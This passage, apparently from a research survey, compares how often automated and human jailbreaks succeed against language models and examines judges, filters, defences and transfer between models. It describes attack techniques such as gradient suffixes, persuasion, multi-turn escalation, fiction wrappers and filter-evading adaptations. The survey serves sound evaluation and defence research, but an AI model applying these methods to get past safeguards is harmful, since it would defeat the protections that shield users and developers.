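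Researchers have now tested circuit breakers against several kinds of attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests, the automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3% of requests, and human professionals succeeded on 51.7%. Huang and colleagues reached 65% with 50 transferred suffixes, and Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with reinforcement learning. The studies used different requests and judges, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. Still, an algorithm eventually did better against this defence than the professionals had, which suggests that the professionals led in 2024 largely because the algorithms were weak.

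Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable, despite a 96% success rate against RPO, because the space of possible prompts is vast and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work directly with text.

### One algorithm against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search algorithm only on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Prompt injection tests whether an AI agent follows the wrong person's instructions, so the result applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The algorithm succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, using up to 800 queries in each, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

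The human success rate of 100% pools everyone who tried, often hundreds of people, while the algorithm had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two did worse than the algorithm. The human success rate is lower still when counted by submission. Against a defence called MELON, 0% to 2.4% of human submissions worked, depending on the model.

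These contest figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 100% figure matters to a company facing many attackers, while the 75% figure is the fairer comparison with a single run. Submission rates are a poor measure of skill because beginners make many of the attempts. The contest also rewarded short prompts, so participants had reason to keep experimenting after they succeeded.

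An algorithm could also get several runs. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success would be 90% with two runs and 97% with three. Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help because results vary between runs, though restarts would add nothing if the algorithm always failed in the same nine scenarios. In October 2025, they concluded that people were still the stronger attackers. But AI agents have since written better token-search algorithms than the published ones, as *Claudini* showed.

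### Making the conditions equal

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. Some compare unlike quantities, and others use measurements that do not capture what they are meant to. Comparisons of human and automated attackers can have both problems.

| Condition | How it distorts the comparison | Correction |
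|---|---|---|
| Turns | People hold a conversation, and the algorithm sends one message | Test both with one turn, then both with several |
| Access | The algorithm uses weights or probabilities that a chat user cannot see | Compare attackers with equal access, and report white-box results separately |
| Budget | Thirty minutes of a person's time and GCG's 500 search steps have no common unit | Report success against queries, hours and cost |
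| Pooling | Any success among many people counts, but the algorithm runs once | Compare one person with one run, or give both sides the same total number of queries |
| Adaptation | People respond to the defence, and the algorithm keeps its default settings | Tune the algorithm to each defence |
| Judge | The two sides face different checks | Use one judge for both, and check its errors on each side by hand |

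Some conditions in Li and colleagues' study favoured the automated attacks, even though the human testers did better. GCG and AutoPrompt had the model's weights and the testers did not, so access to the weights cannot explain the testers' lead. Pooling the results of six automated attacks also raised their success rate. On DERTA, GCG alone broke 35.0% of requests, while the six together broke 68.3%.

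Being allowed multiple turns helped the human testers, as 91.6% of their successful jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one. If that share held for every defence, single-turn successes covered only about 4% of requests to RR, 6% to LAT and 7% to DERTA, all below the pooled rates for automated attacks. These figures underestimate what people could do in one turn, because the testers had no reason to limit themselves to one. But they show that the study cannot separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of holding a conversation. Li and colleagues say that their results do not establish that human red-teaming is superior.

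Budgets are harder to equalize. On RR, a successful human attack took 13.9 minutes on average. If every failure used one full 30-minute attempt, testers spent about 87 hours on the 240 requests, not counting review. An algorithm could run many restarts for the same money.

### Conversation or repetition

Some of the advantage of a conversation may come simply from the extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the gain to gradual steering and to feedback from earlier replies. But suppose the attacker had made five separate single-turn attempts, each with an independent 35% chance:

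1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 = 0.88

Repetition alone would then do slightly better than the conversation. This is the most repetition could achieve, because it assumes that every request is equally hard. If the attack always worked on 35% of requests and never on the others, five attempts would still succeed on only 35%. The published figures are therefore consistent with the conversation adding anywhere from 0 to 51 points.

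Repeating a harmful request can elicit a harmful answer without any jailbreak, as Struppek and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, unchanged and at an ordinary randomness setting. A Qwen3 judge classified at least one answer as harmful for half the requests. In the paper's main test, the rate for this model was zero with the baseline of plain requests.

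The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared automated rewriting with DeepInception, the nested-fiction jailbreak, on Vicuna. Rewriting led by 32 points when it could use up to 25 responses and DeepInception could use one. DeepInception led by 50 points when each could use at most five. Rewriting also went from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

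Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's own budget and judge, then under equal limits. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, attack's own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges must agree |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
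| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, which leads the model from harmless questions towards the harmful one, rose from fourth place to first. FITD's rate dropped entirely because of the stricter judging, since the rate with the larger budget was also 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

*MT-JailBench* also compared Crescendo's prompt writer, which repeated one strategy with random variation, with XTeaming's, which worked through a list of different strategies. Crescendo's eventually did about as well and got near its best rate in fewer runs. Repeated sampling can therefore replace much of the deliberate variety in these attacks. But the test compared whole conversations only with each other, so it doesn't show that repeated single messages could replace a conversation.

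*MultiBreak* (2026) has evidence that conversation does matter. With one attempt each, multi-turn dialogues succeeded more often than single prompts written for the same harmful aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. Some of those dialogues contained prompts that look harmless on their own. But a separate program wrote the single prompts, so they may have differed in quality from the dialogues. The benchmark also groups its dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, so the dialogues may have been chosen because they had already worked.

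A tester could separate the explanations by giving the same attacker five messages in three arrangements:

1. Send the same prompt in five new conversations, which measures repetition.
2. Revise the prompt after each reply but always start a new conversation, which adds feedback.
3. Revise it within a single conversation, which adds context.

If success rises only in the last arrangement, the conversation itself is causing the increase. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this design. It limits multi-turn attacks to five turns and sets PAIR to five revisions, so both query the target about equally often. The target doesn't see PAIR's earlier attempts.

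### Judges that favour one kind of attack

The judge can decide whether a readable attack beats an optimized one. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored the replies in three ways. Averaged over the models, the results for GCG and the persuasion attack PAP were:

| Judge | GCG | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 66.0% | 62.0% |
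| Fine-tuned classifier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 26.7% | 52.7% |

GCG was three times as successful as persuasion according to the classifier, but half as successful according to Qwen3's scores. The measures disagreed most on requests translated into languages with little training data, where the attack success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to these requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

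False alarms also add up over many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies, if its errors are independent. This inflates the measured success rate of an algorithm that tries hundreds of prompts far more than that of a person who tries ten.

If a tester knows a judge's error rates on single replies, a simple formula corrects for them:

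true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that HarmBench's own judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies and misses 18% of harmful ones. At those error rates, if the judge flagged 50% of replies as harmful, the true share would be about 59%.

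The formula fails if the judge makes different errors on human and automated attacks, as GPT-4o seems to have done in Li and colleagues' study. It often accepted partial answers or unrelated harmful text from automated attacks, but rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. Evaluators should therefore estimate f and m separately for human and automated attacks. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a jailbreak of either kind as successful only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it. Human attackers still succeeded more often, even though their jailbreaks had to pass an extra human check.

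### Where automation comes out ahead

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite in data from Crucible, an online platform where users attack language models to extract a secret or misuse a tool. The data cover 1,674 users and 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of those they worked on only manually.

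More than half of the "automated" cases were hybrids in which the same user also worked by hand. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time and purely automated work 76.9%, so automation did well even without manual work. But automated sessions averaged far more attempts than manual ones (472.5 versus 8.0). The researchers' first sorting rules labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three messages counted as a manual failure.

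Users also chose their own method. Those who can write an attack program may already be better attackers, and people seldom write one for a challenge they can solve in minutes. The success rate was higher with automation on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty do not explain the result, though often only a few users had automated their attacks on a given challenge. Skill and persistence remain plausible explanations. To measure the effect of automation, a tester could randomly assign similar people to work with or without it for the same number of hours.

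*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian model, for two hours each. They had no time to run optimization attacks, but they could paste in triggers that algorithms had found for other models. These triggers succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%), the highest rate of any category. Gradual escalation, false premises and similar ways of corrupting the context came next, succeeding in 34 of 198 (17.2%). Plain requests succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%).

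The sample is too small to rank the leading categories. A 95% confidence interval for the triggers runs from about 14% to 37%, which includes the 17.2%. The ranking also depends on how broadly the researchers defined their categories. The hand-written DAN prompts, which they counted within larger categories, worked in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%. Students chose their own techniques and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the success rates may not reflect the techniques alone. The contest tested only static triggers, so its results don't establish how well GCG would have done if run directly against Minerva.

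### Attacks under the same fluency limit

Since a perplexity filter stopped most of GCG's suffixes in Du and colleagues' tests, a developer might hope to worry only about readable attacks. Boreiko and colleagues tested this by holding every attack to the same limit on unusual text. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens and estimated the probability of each token from the one before it:

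P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = count(w_(n−1), w_n) / count(w_(n−1))

Their filter rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable by this measure, with the limit set so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. The filter stopped nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes and those from PRS, Andriushchenko and colleagues' combination of a hand-written template and random search. PAIR's readable prompts mostly passed. A static test alone would have suggested that only the readable attacks still mattered.

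The researchers then adapted each attack to propose only text that would pass the filter. They ran the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models, and averaged the results:

| Attack | ASR without the filter | ASR after adapting to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, a token search that favours fluent text | 10% | 10% |

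Adaptation restored most of GCG's success, and GCG again did better than PAIR. A stricter filter held PRS's success rate to about 25% on Llama-2-7B, but it would also reject about 5% of natural text.

A prompt can pass the filter and still be unreadable, because common pairs of tokens can form nonsense. The comparison also included no human attackers, allowed only one turn, and used an older model, Mixtral, to write PAIR's prompts. Hagendorff and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger attacking model in a longer conversation could do much better. PRS's lead can't be credited to the algorithm alone, because a person wrote the template around its optimized suffix.

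## Checking whether resistance to one kind predicts resistance to the other

A developer who finds that a model resists GCG might hope to skip some of the role-play and persuasion tests. That would be safe only if resistance to one kind of attack predicts resistance to the other. Researchers have studied this in three ways, each with its own question:

- Do models that resist one kind of attack also tend to resist the other?
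- Does training a model against one kind also protect it against the other?
- Does a prompt that breaks one model also break similar models?

Resistance to the two kinds may be correlated across models because developers that take safety seriously produce models that resist both, even if training against GCG alone would do nothing to prevent role-play jailbreaks. Two models can also have the same attack success rate but fail on different prompts.

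The pattern has exceptions in both directions. People broke CYGNET more often than they broke RR, although automated attacks had been less successful against CYGNET than against RR. In February 2026, researchers reported that an automated attack had broken a classifier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

### Search and persuasion on three frontier models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks were TAP, a tree search guided by the target's replies, and PAP, a single attempt at persuasion with no feedback. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

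The models often returned an empty reply, which can never count as harmful. Franco therefore calculated each rate twice, once over all attempts and once over those with a non-empty reply, including written refusals.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
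| PAP, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When the models replied, tree search (TAP) broke all three at similar rates, but persuasion (PAP) worked about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The models rank in the same order under both attacks, so a rank correlation would be perfect, but the order is little help to a tester who wants to know how large the risk is. A tester who knew all three TAP rates and Opus 4.8's PAP rate, and assumed that the two kinds of rate rise and fall together, would predict PAP rates of 3.0% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Fable 5.1. The first prediction is more than four times the true rate, and the second is less than half the true rate.

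The difference between the two ways of counting comes from a simple product:

P(harmful) = P(answered) × P(harmful | answered)

For TAP, Fable 5's rate was 5.0% overall and 9.7% among answered attempts, so it answered about 52% of attempts. The same calculation gives 84% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against tree search came largely from declining to reply. That is a fair description, but the two models' rates among answered attempts are not directly comparable, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 did not answer the prompts most likely to break it, its rate among the rest would understate how breakable it is. An empty reply is also a good defence for the developer, so a safety assessment needs the overall rates as well.

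The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness. Franco added that model in a later round, when a newer language model wrote the attacks, so its higher persuasion rate could come partly from the stronger attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped TAP and PAP about equally, and that the TAP gap between the two Fable models was "exactly zero" among answered attempts, but the paper's own rates for the two models are 9.7% and 12.1%. A better writer might also help PAP more than TAP, because PAP has one chance with each prompt, while TAP can discard a bad prompt and try again. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is cleaner because both faced the same attacker. Their TAP rates among answered attempts were nearly equal, but their PAP rates still differed by a factor of more than four.

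Franco ran no gradient attack, and both TAP and PAP produce readable text. The study therefore compares searching for a prompt that works with asking once, and it can't establish whether a model that resists persuasion would also resist a GCG suffix.

Franco's results show that human-crafted jailbreaks are too varied to treat as one kind. Besides persuasion, Franco tried fixed disguises, including encodings, split-up requests and DAN-style role-play. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, these succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasion worked on Opus 4.8 about 18 times as often, so a tester who used only these old templates would have wrongly concluded that the model resisted human methods almost completely.

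The models were also weak on different subjects. With TAP and PAP combined, requests about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of requests succeeded, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% while persuasion became far more effective overall, two changes that a single robustness score would hide.

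### Ranking models by two attacks

JailbreakBench, a chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has 100 harmful requests in ten categories. GCG, PAIR and a popular hand-written template each succeeded on fewer than 5% of them against Llama-2, but PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a random-search suffix, succeeded on about 90%. The first three attacks were too weak for that model, so their low success rates weren't evidence of general resistance, even though the attacks had so little in common.

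*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger grid of results, covering the success rates of 13 attacks on ten models. We can use it to check directly whether the models rank in the same order against PRS, an optimization attack, as against PAP, a persuasion attack. In the table below, rank 1 is the most resistant model, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | PRS | Rank | PAP | Rank |
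|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0% | 2 | 10.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 2 | 33.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 2 | 61.5% | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 4 | 15.0% | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 5 | 60.0% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 6.5 | 62.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 6.5 | 66.0% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 8 | 75.0% | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 9 | 39.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 10 | 63.5% | 8 |

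Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 61.5) / (10 × 99) = 0.63

Adjusting for ties lowers the correlation slightly, to 0.62. Models that resist PRS therefore tend to resist PAP too, but with only ten models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.9.

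Most of that correlation comes from the gap between two groups. Four models had PRS rates of 5% or less, and six had rates above 90%. Three of the four resistant models also had the lowest PAP rates. Among the six vulnerable models, the correlation is only 0.09, so their PRS rates barely predict their PAP rates. For example, Llama-3-8B was the second easiest of the six to break with PRS but the hardest to break with PAP.

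The gap may be partly due to attackers' limited access rather than better safety training. PRS works best when the attacker can see the probabilities of the target's tokens, and the search is weaker without them. The four models with low PRS rates are all closed commercial systems.

A model's resistance can differ just as much between two attacks that both use readable text. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword a request and place it inside another task, such as completing code. Its rank correlation with PAP across the same ten models is 0.45, lower than the correlation between PAP and PRS, though the difference is far too small to be reliable with ten models. ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini, two models that PRS hardly broke and that resisted PAP well. It never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, where PAP succeeded on 61.5% of requests. Grouping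 attacks as "optimized" and "human" would hide these differences.

The choice of judge can also change how models rank, and so change any correlation calculated from the rankings. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable, with an ASR of 40.8%, according to a rule that looked for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the content of the replies instead, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 18.4%, and only one model had a lower rate. The rule matched straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful jailbreaks. Niloy and Rahaman had not checked the content judge against human labels either, but the example shows how a small error in judging can make a model look resistant to one attack and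 vulnerable to another.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Testing more attacks reveals more exceptions. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into working attack programs. One agent planned each program, a second wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan. They reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. They then ran all 30 on ten models, with the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

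On GPT-5.1, the average attack success rate was 29.5%. Six attacks never worked, including TAP and DeepInception, the nested-fiction jailbreak, but one that mixes a harmful task with a harmless one succeeded 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower average of 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. However, Mousetrap, which disguises a request and gives the model steps for recovering it, succeeded on 82% of requests, and an attack that places the request inside a crime report succeeded on 51.1%.

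A small selection of attacks could easily have missed these weaknesses. Only five of the 30 attacks reached 20% on GPT-OSS-120B. If a tester had picked three of the 30 at random, the chance of missing all five would have been:

(25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 57%

With ten attacks, the chance falls to 11%. A tester can do better than random choice by picking attacks that work in different ways, and Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set.

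The most effective search method depended on the target model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise a prompt after each reply averaged a 71.5% success rate, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for revision and 50.9% for random variants. The effect of the prompt's form also varied by model. Attacks that wrap a request in code, equations or database queries averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

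These averages come from attacks run with the settings in their original papers, so some attacks had many more attempts than others. Most of the random-variant attacks also write a different kind of prompt from the revising attacks, so the search method may not explain the reversal. The collection includes no white-box attacks, so GCG is absent here too. The grid is good evidence that one black-box attack's results poorly predict another's, but it doesn't show how well any of them would predict the result of a gradient search.

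### Training against one kind

Even if the same models tend to resist both kinds, training against one might not produce resistance to the other. HarmBench tested this in 2024 with a defence called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model while GCG kept attacking it, so the model had to learn to refuse requests with suffixes that changed throughout training.

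After the model was trained against gradient search, the gradient-search attack GCG succeeded on only about 6% of requests, and a fixed collection of human jailbreaks succeeded on about 14%. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request in ordinary language, still succeeded on about 48% and about 61%.

The low rate for human jailbreaks is hard to explain by readability, since those prompts are readable too. But they came from a fixed list, while PAIR and TAP could adjust to the target, so the results fit a division between static and adaptive attacks better than one between human and optimized text. It may also matter that a GCG suffix leaves the original request in plain words. A model can defeat the suffix by learning to refuse whatever comes before it, but this helps less when an attacker has reworded the request.

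One response is to train on both kinds of attack. *MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), starts from readable rewrites of harmful requests and then adds small continuous changes to their token embeddings. The model therefore trains against new wording and against disturbances that no wording would produce. The paper counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks works on it. By that measure, fewer than 20% of requests were broken, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. The result supports training on a mixture, but it is weaker evidence about whether protection spreads to unfamiliar attacks, because the training rewrites resembled some of the attacks in the test.

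Circuit breakers take another route. They respond to harmful content in the model's activations, so in principle the type of attack shouldn't matter. Xu and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced each attack's success rate, as a share of its original value:

reduction = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (template and random search) | 90% | 90% |
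| PAP (persuasion) | 96% | 68% |
| PAIR (revision by a language model) | 76% | 47% |
| DrAttack (request split into fragments) | 97% | 23% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 24% | 63% |

The defence helped against both an optimized attack and persuasion, as a developer would hope from training that isn't tied to one kind of attack. But it left large gaps, which differed between the two models. Llama-3-8B was weakest against a multi-turn conversation, and Mistral-7B against a request split into fragments. A developer could not have relied on one model's test results to judge the other, even though both used the same defence. These figures apply only to the attacks in the table, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack was far more successful.

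### Adding values during pretraining

All of these defences change a model after pretraining, the stage where it learns from its main body of text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to influence what the model learns from the start. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model, and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. A document about a fraud, for instance, might have a comment about honesty in the middle. The reflections were meant to give the model a character with consistent values, and later training on conversations was meant to attach that character to the assistant.

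The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage, and some in both. Two comparison models had no reflections in their training data, and one of these also learned nothing from documents classified as harmful. All the models then had the same training on conversations.

The tests covered both kinds of jailbreak. Some requests were plain, some used persuasion or role-play, and others carried attacks optimized against Vicuna. PAIR and PEZ (a gradient search for suffixes) attacked the models directly. Every version with reflections had a lower average attack success rate than the comparison models.

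That is encouraging, because nobody had designed the reflections around a particular attack. It is weaker evidence of protection against gradient attacks, because an average over eight tests can fall mainly because of a few of them. PEZ is also a weak test, since it never broke Llama-2 in Zou and colleagues' tests on individual requests.

The timing of the reflections affected jailbreak resistance and values differently. To measure values, Minder and colleagues gave the models moral dilemmas in which one option was risky behaviour such as deception, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Models trained on reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only at the end. But reflections at the end protected against jailbreaks at least as well as reflections from the start.

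The researchers also changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Refusals broke down in every version, while choices in the dilemmas barely changed. So a model's resistance to jailbreaks can disappear while its measured preferences stay almost the same. The dilemmas are multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the honest answer may still act differently in a long conversation. Still, these results make it risky to treat attack success rate as a measurement of values.

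The models also lost their protection easily through further training. After the researchers trained the finished models on chemistry lessons, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 lessons brought it back to about 2%. The models with reflections from the start had no clear advantage here, although they kept their lead on the moral dilemmas.

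### Whether the same prompts break similar models

A jailbreak that works on several models suggests a weakness they share. Xu and colleagues took prompts made for four source models and tried them on three others. Prompts from PRS worked on 43% of attempts, the highest rate of any attack, and prompts from PAP worked on 36%. They also divided each attack's success rate on the new model by its rate on the source:

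transfer ratio = ASR on the new model / ASR on the source model

The average ratio was 0.46 for PRS and 0.90 for PAP, so PRS prompts lost about half their effect on new models, while PAP's persuasive prompts lost little. This would be expected if part of an optimized suffix fits the details of a particular model. But the ratio also depends on how strong the two models' defences are. PAIR's ratio was 1.34, probably because the new models were easier to break than the sources, since a prompt can hardly gain strength by moving to another model.

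To separate such differences from chance, researchers need models that share almost everything. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 collections of pretraining data. For each collection, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the pretraining seed, which sets a model's random starting values and the order of its data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, producing 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

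Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers recorded how often the model did not refuse, then calculated how closely these rates matched between two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts broke both models in the same pattern. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even identical models would fall short of 1, so the researchers corrected for this noise:

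corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' results, estimated by comparing one half of each model's answers with the other. For example, if r were 0.78 and both reliabilities were 0.96, the corrected value would be 0.81.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
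| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run weakens the correlation between two models' results much more than new data does. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one set of results that the other can account for, is about 97% for two copies from the same pretraining run. It falls to 66% when the second model comes from a new run on the same data, and to 61% when the data changes too.

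The seed mattered less than the individual run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware. Tiny differences in how processors carry out calculations were enough to change the course of training, and the average correlation among these runs was 0.844. Sharing only the starting values, or only the order of the data, made no detectable difference.

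These differences change the conclusions a tester would reach. The collection included 91 jailbreak templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Even a template that led another by 10 to 20 percentage points lost its lead about a quarter of the time on a model from a new run.

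The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models broke on average, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for the remaining 19%. Data thus had a large effect on how vulnerable a model was but little effect on which prompts broke it. Even so, comparing two collections of data using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. This is a reason for caution about *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which compares training methods without repeating each run under several seeds.

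The study's largest models are tiny by 2026 standards, and it used fixed prompts from public collections, with no gradient search. Its automatic judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. When two authors labelled 1,200 replies by hand, models from the same run still matched better than models from different runs, so the judge's mistakes don't explain the main result. It is unknown whether GCG suffixes are more or less specific to one run than these readable prompts, but their transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 shows that at least some exploit a widespread weakness.

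### Reading values from a single jailbreak

Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a tester needs more than one successful prompt to conclude that a model's training data and safety lessons don't instill a firm value against helping with serious harm. When a persuasive argument or other prompt broke one of their models at least nine times in ten, it was equally reliable against a model from a new run on the same data and safety lessons in only 60.9% of cases.

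Success on the second model also wouldn't settle whether the two models share pretraining data. Prompts carried over 60.9% of the time between models with the same data and 58.7% between models with different data, so a success favors shared data by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. Most of the transfer must come from something all the models have in common. That could be the strength of the prompt, a general weakness of language models, or the safety training, which was the same in nearly all of them.

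One explanation for the differences is that chance events in training give models different values. Another is that the models have much the same values, or much the same lack of them, and chance affects which wordings get past their refusals. The study measured only refusals, so it can't rule out either explanation, but one result fits the second better. Some templates are strong on every request, and some requests are hard to refuse in any template. When the researchers removed both effects, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. How a particular template worked with a particular request varied most. A difference in values should affect many requests that involve the same harm, whichever template is used.

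A single successful jailbreak shows only that one wording worked on one request, which is poor evidence about the model's values. A tester can get better evidence by keeping the argument and varying the wording and the request. If the same moral argument works in ten different wordings and on several related requests, its success is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. If it works in only one wording, the tester has found a flaw in the model's refusals but learned little about what the model would do when it understood the request. This check is harder to apply to a GCG suffix, because the suffix has no meaning to preserve in a rewording.

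This doesn't make the jailbreak less serious for the model in which it was found. A developer who retrains a model on the same data also needs to search for jailbreaks again, because runs vary and the new model may be vulnerable to some that didn't work on the old one.

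## Looking inside the model to see what each attack changes

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine how it computes a reply to see whether a GCG suffix and a role-play prompt defeat refusal in the same way. They have mostly looked for two signals, one that the request is harmful and one that the model is about to refuse.

### How researchers find a direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers, such as the first rising while the third falls. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a model and subtracted the average activations:

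r = (1/N) Σ x(harmful request) − (1/M) Σ x(harmless request)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and N and M are the numbers of requests. The researchers calculated r at every layer for each of the template tokens, which follow the request and mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They then kept the version of r that best controlled refusal on other requests.

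Suppose, for illustration, that activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (3, 0), so only the first number matters. Researchers can test a direction by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs:

- Adding r to a harmless request's activations of (1, 3) gives (4, 3), which should make the model refuse.
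- Removing the direction from a harmful request's activations of (5, 2) gives (0, 2), which should stop it refusing.

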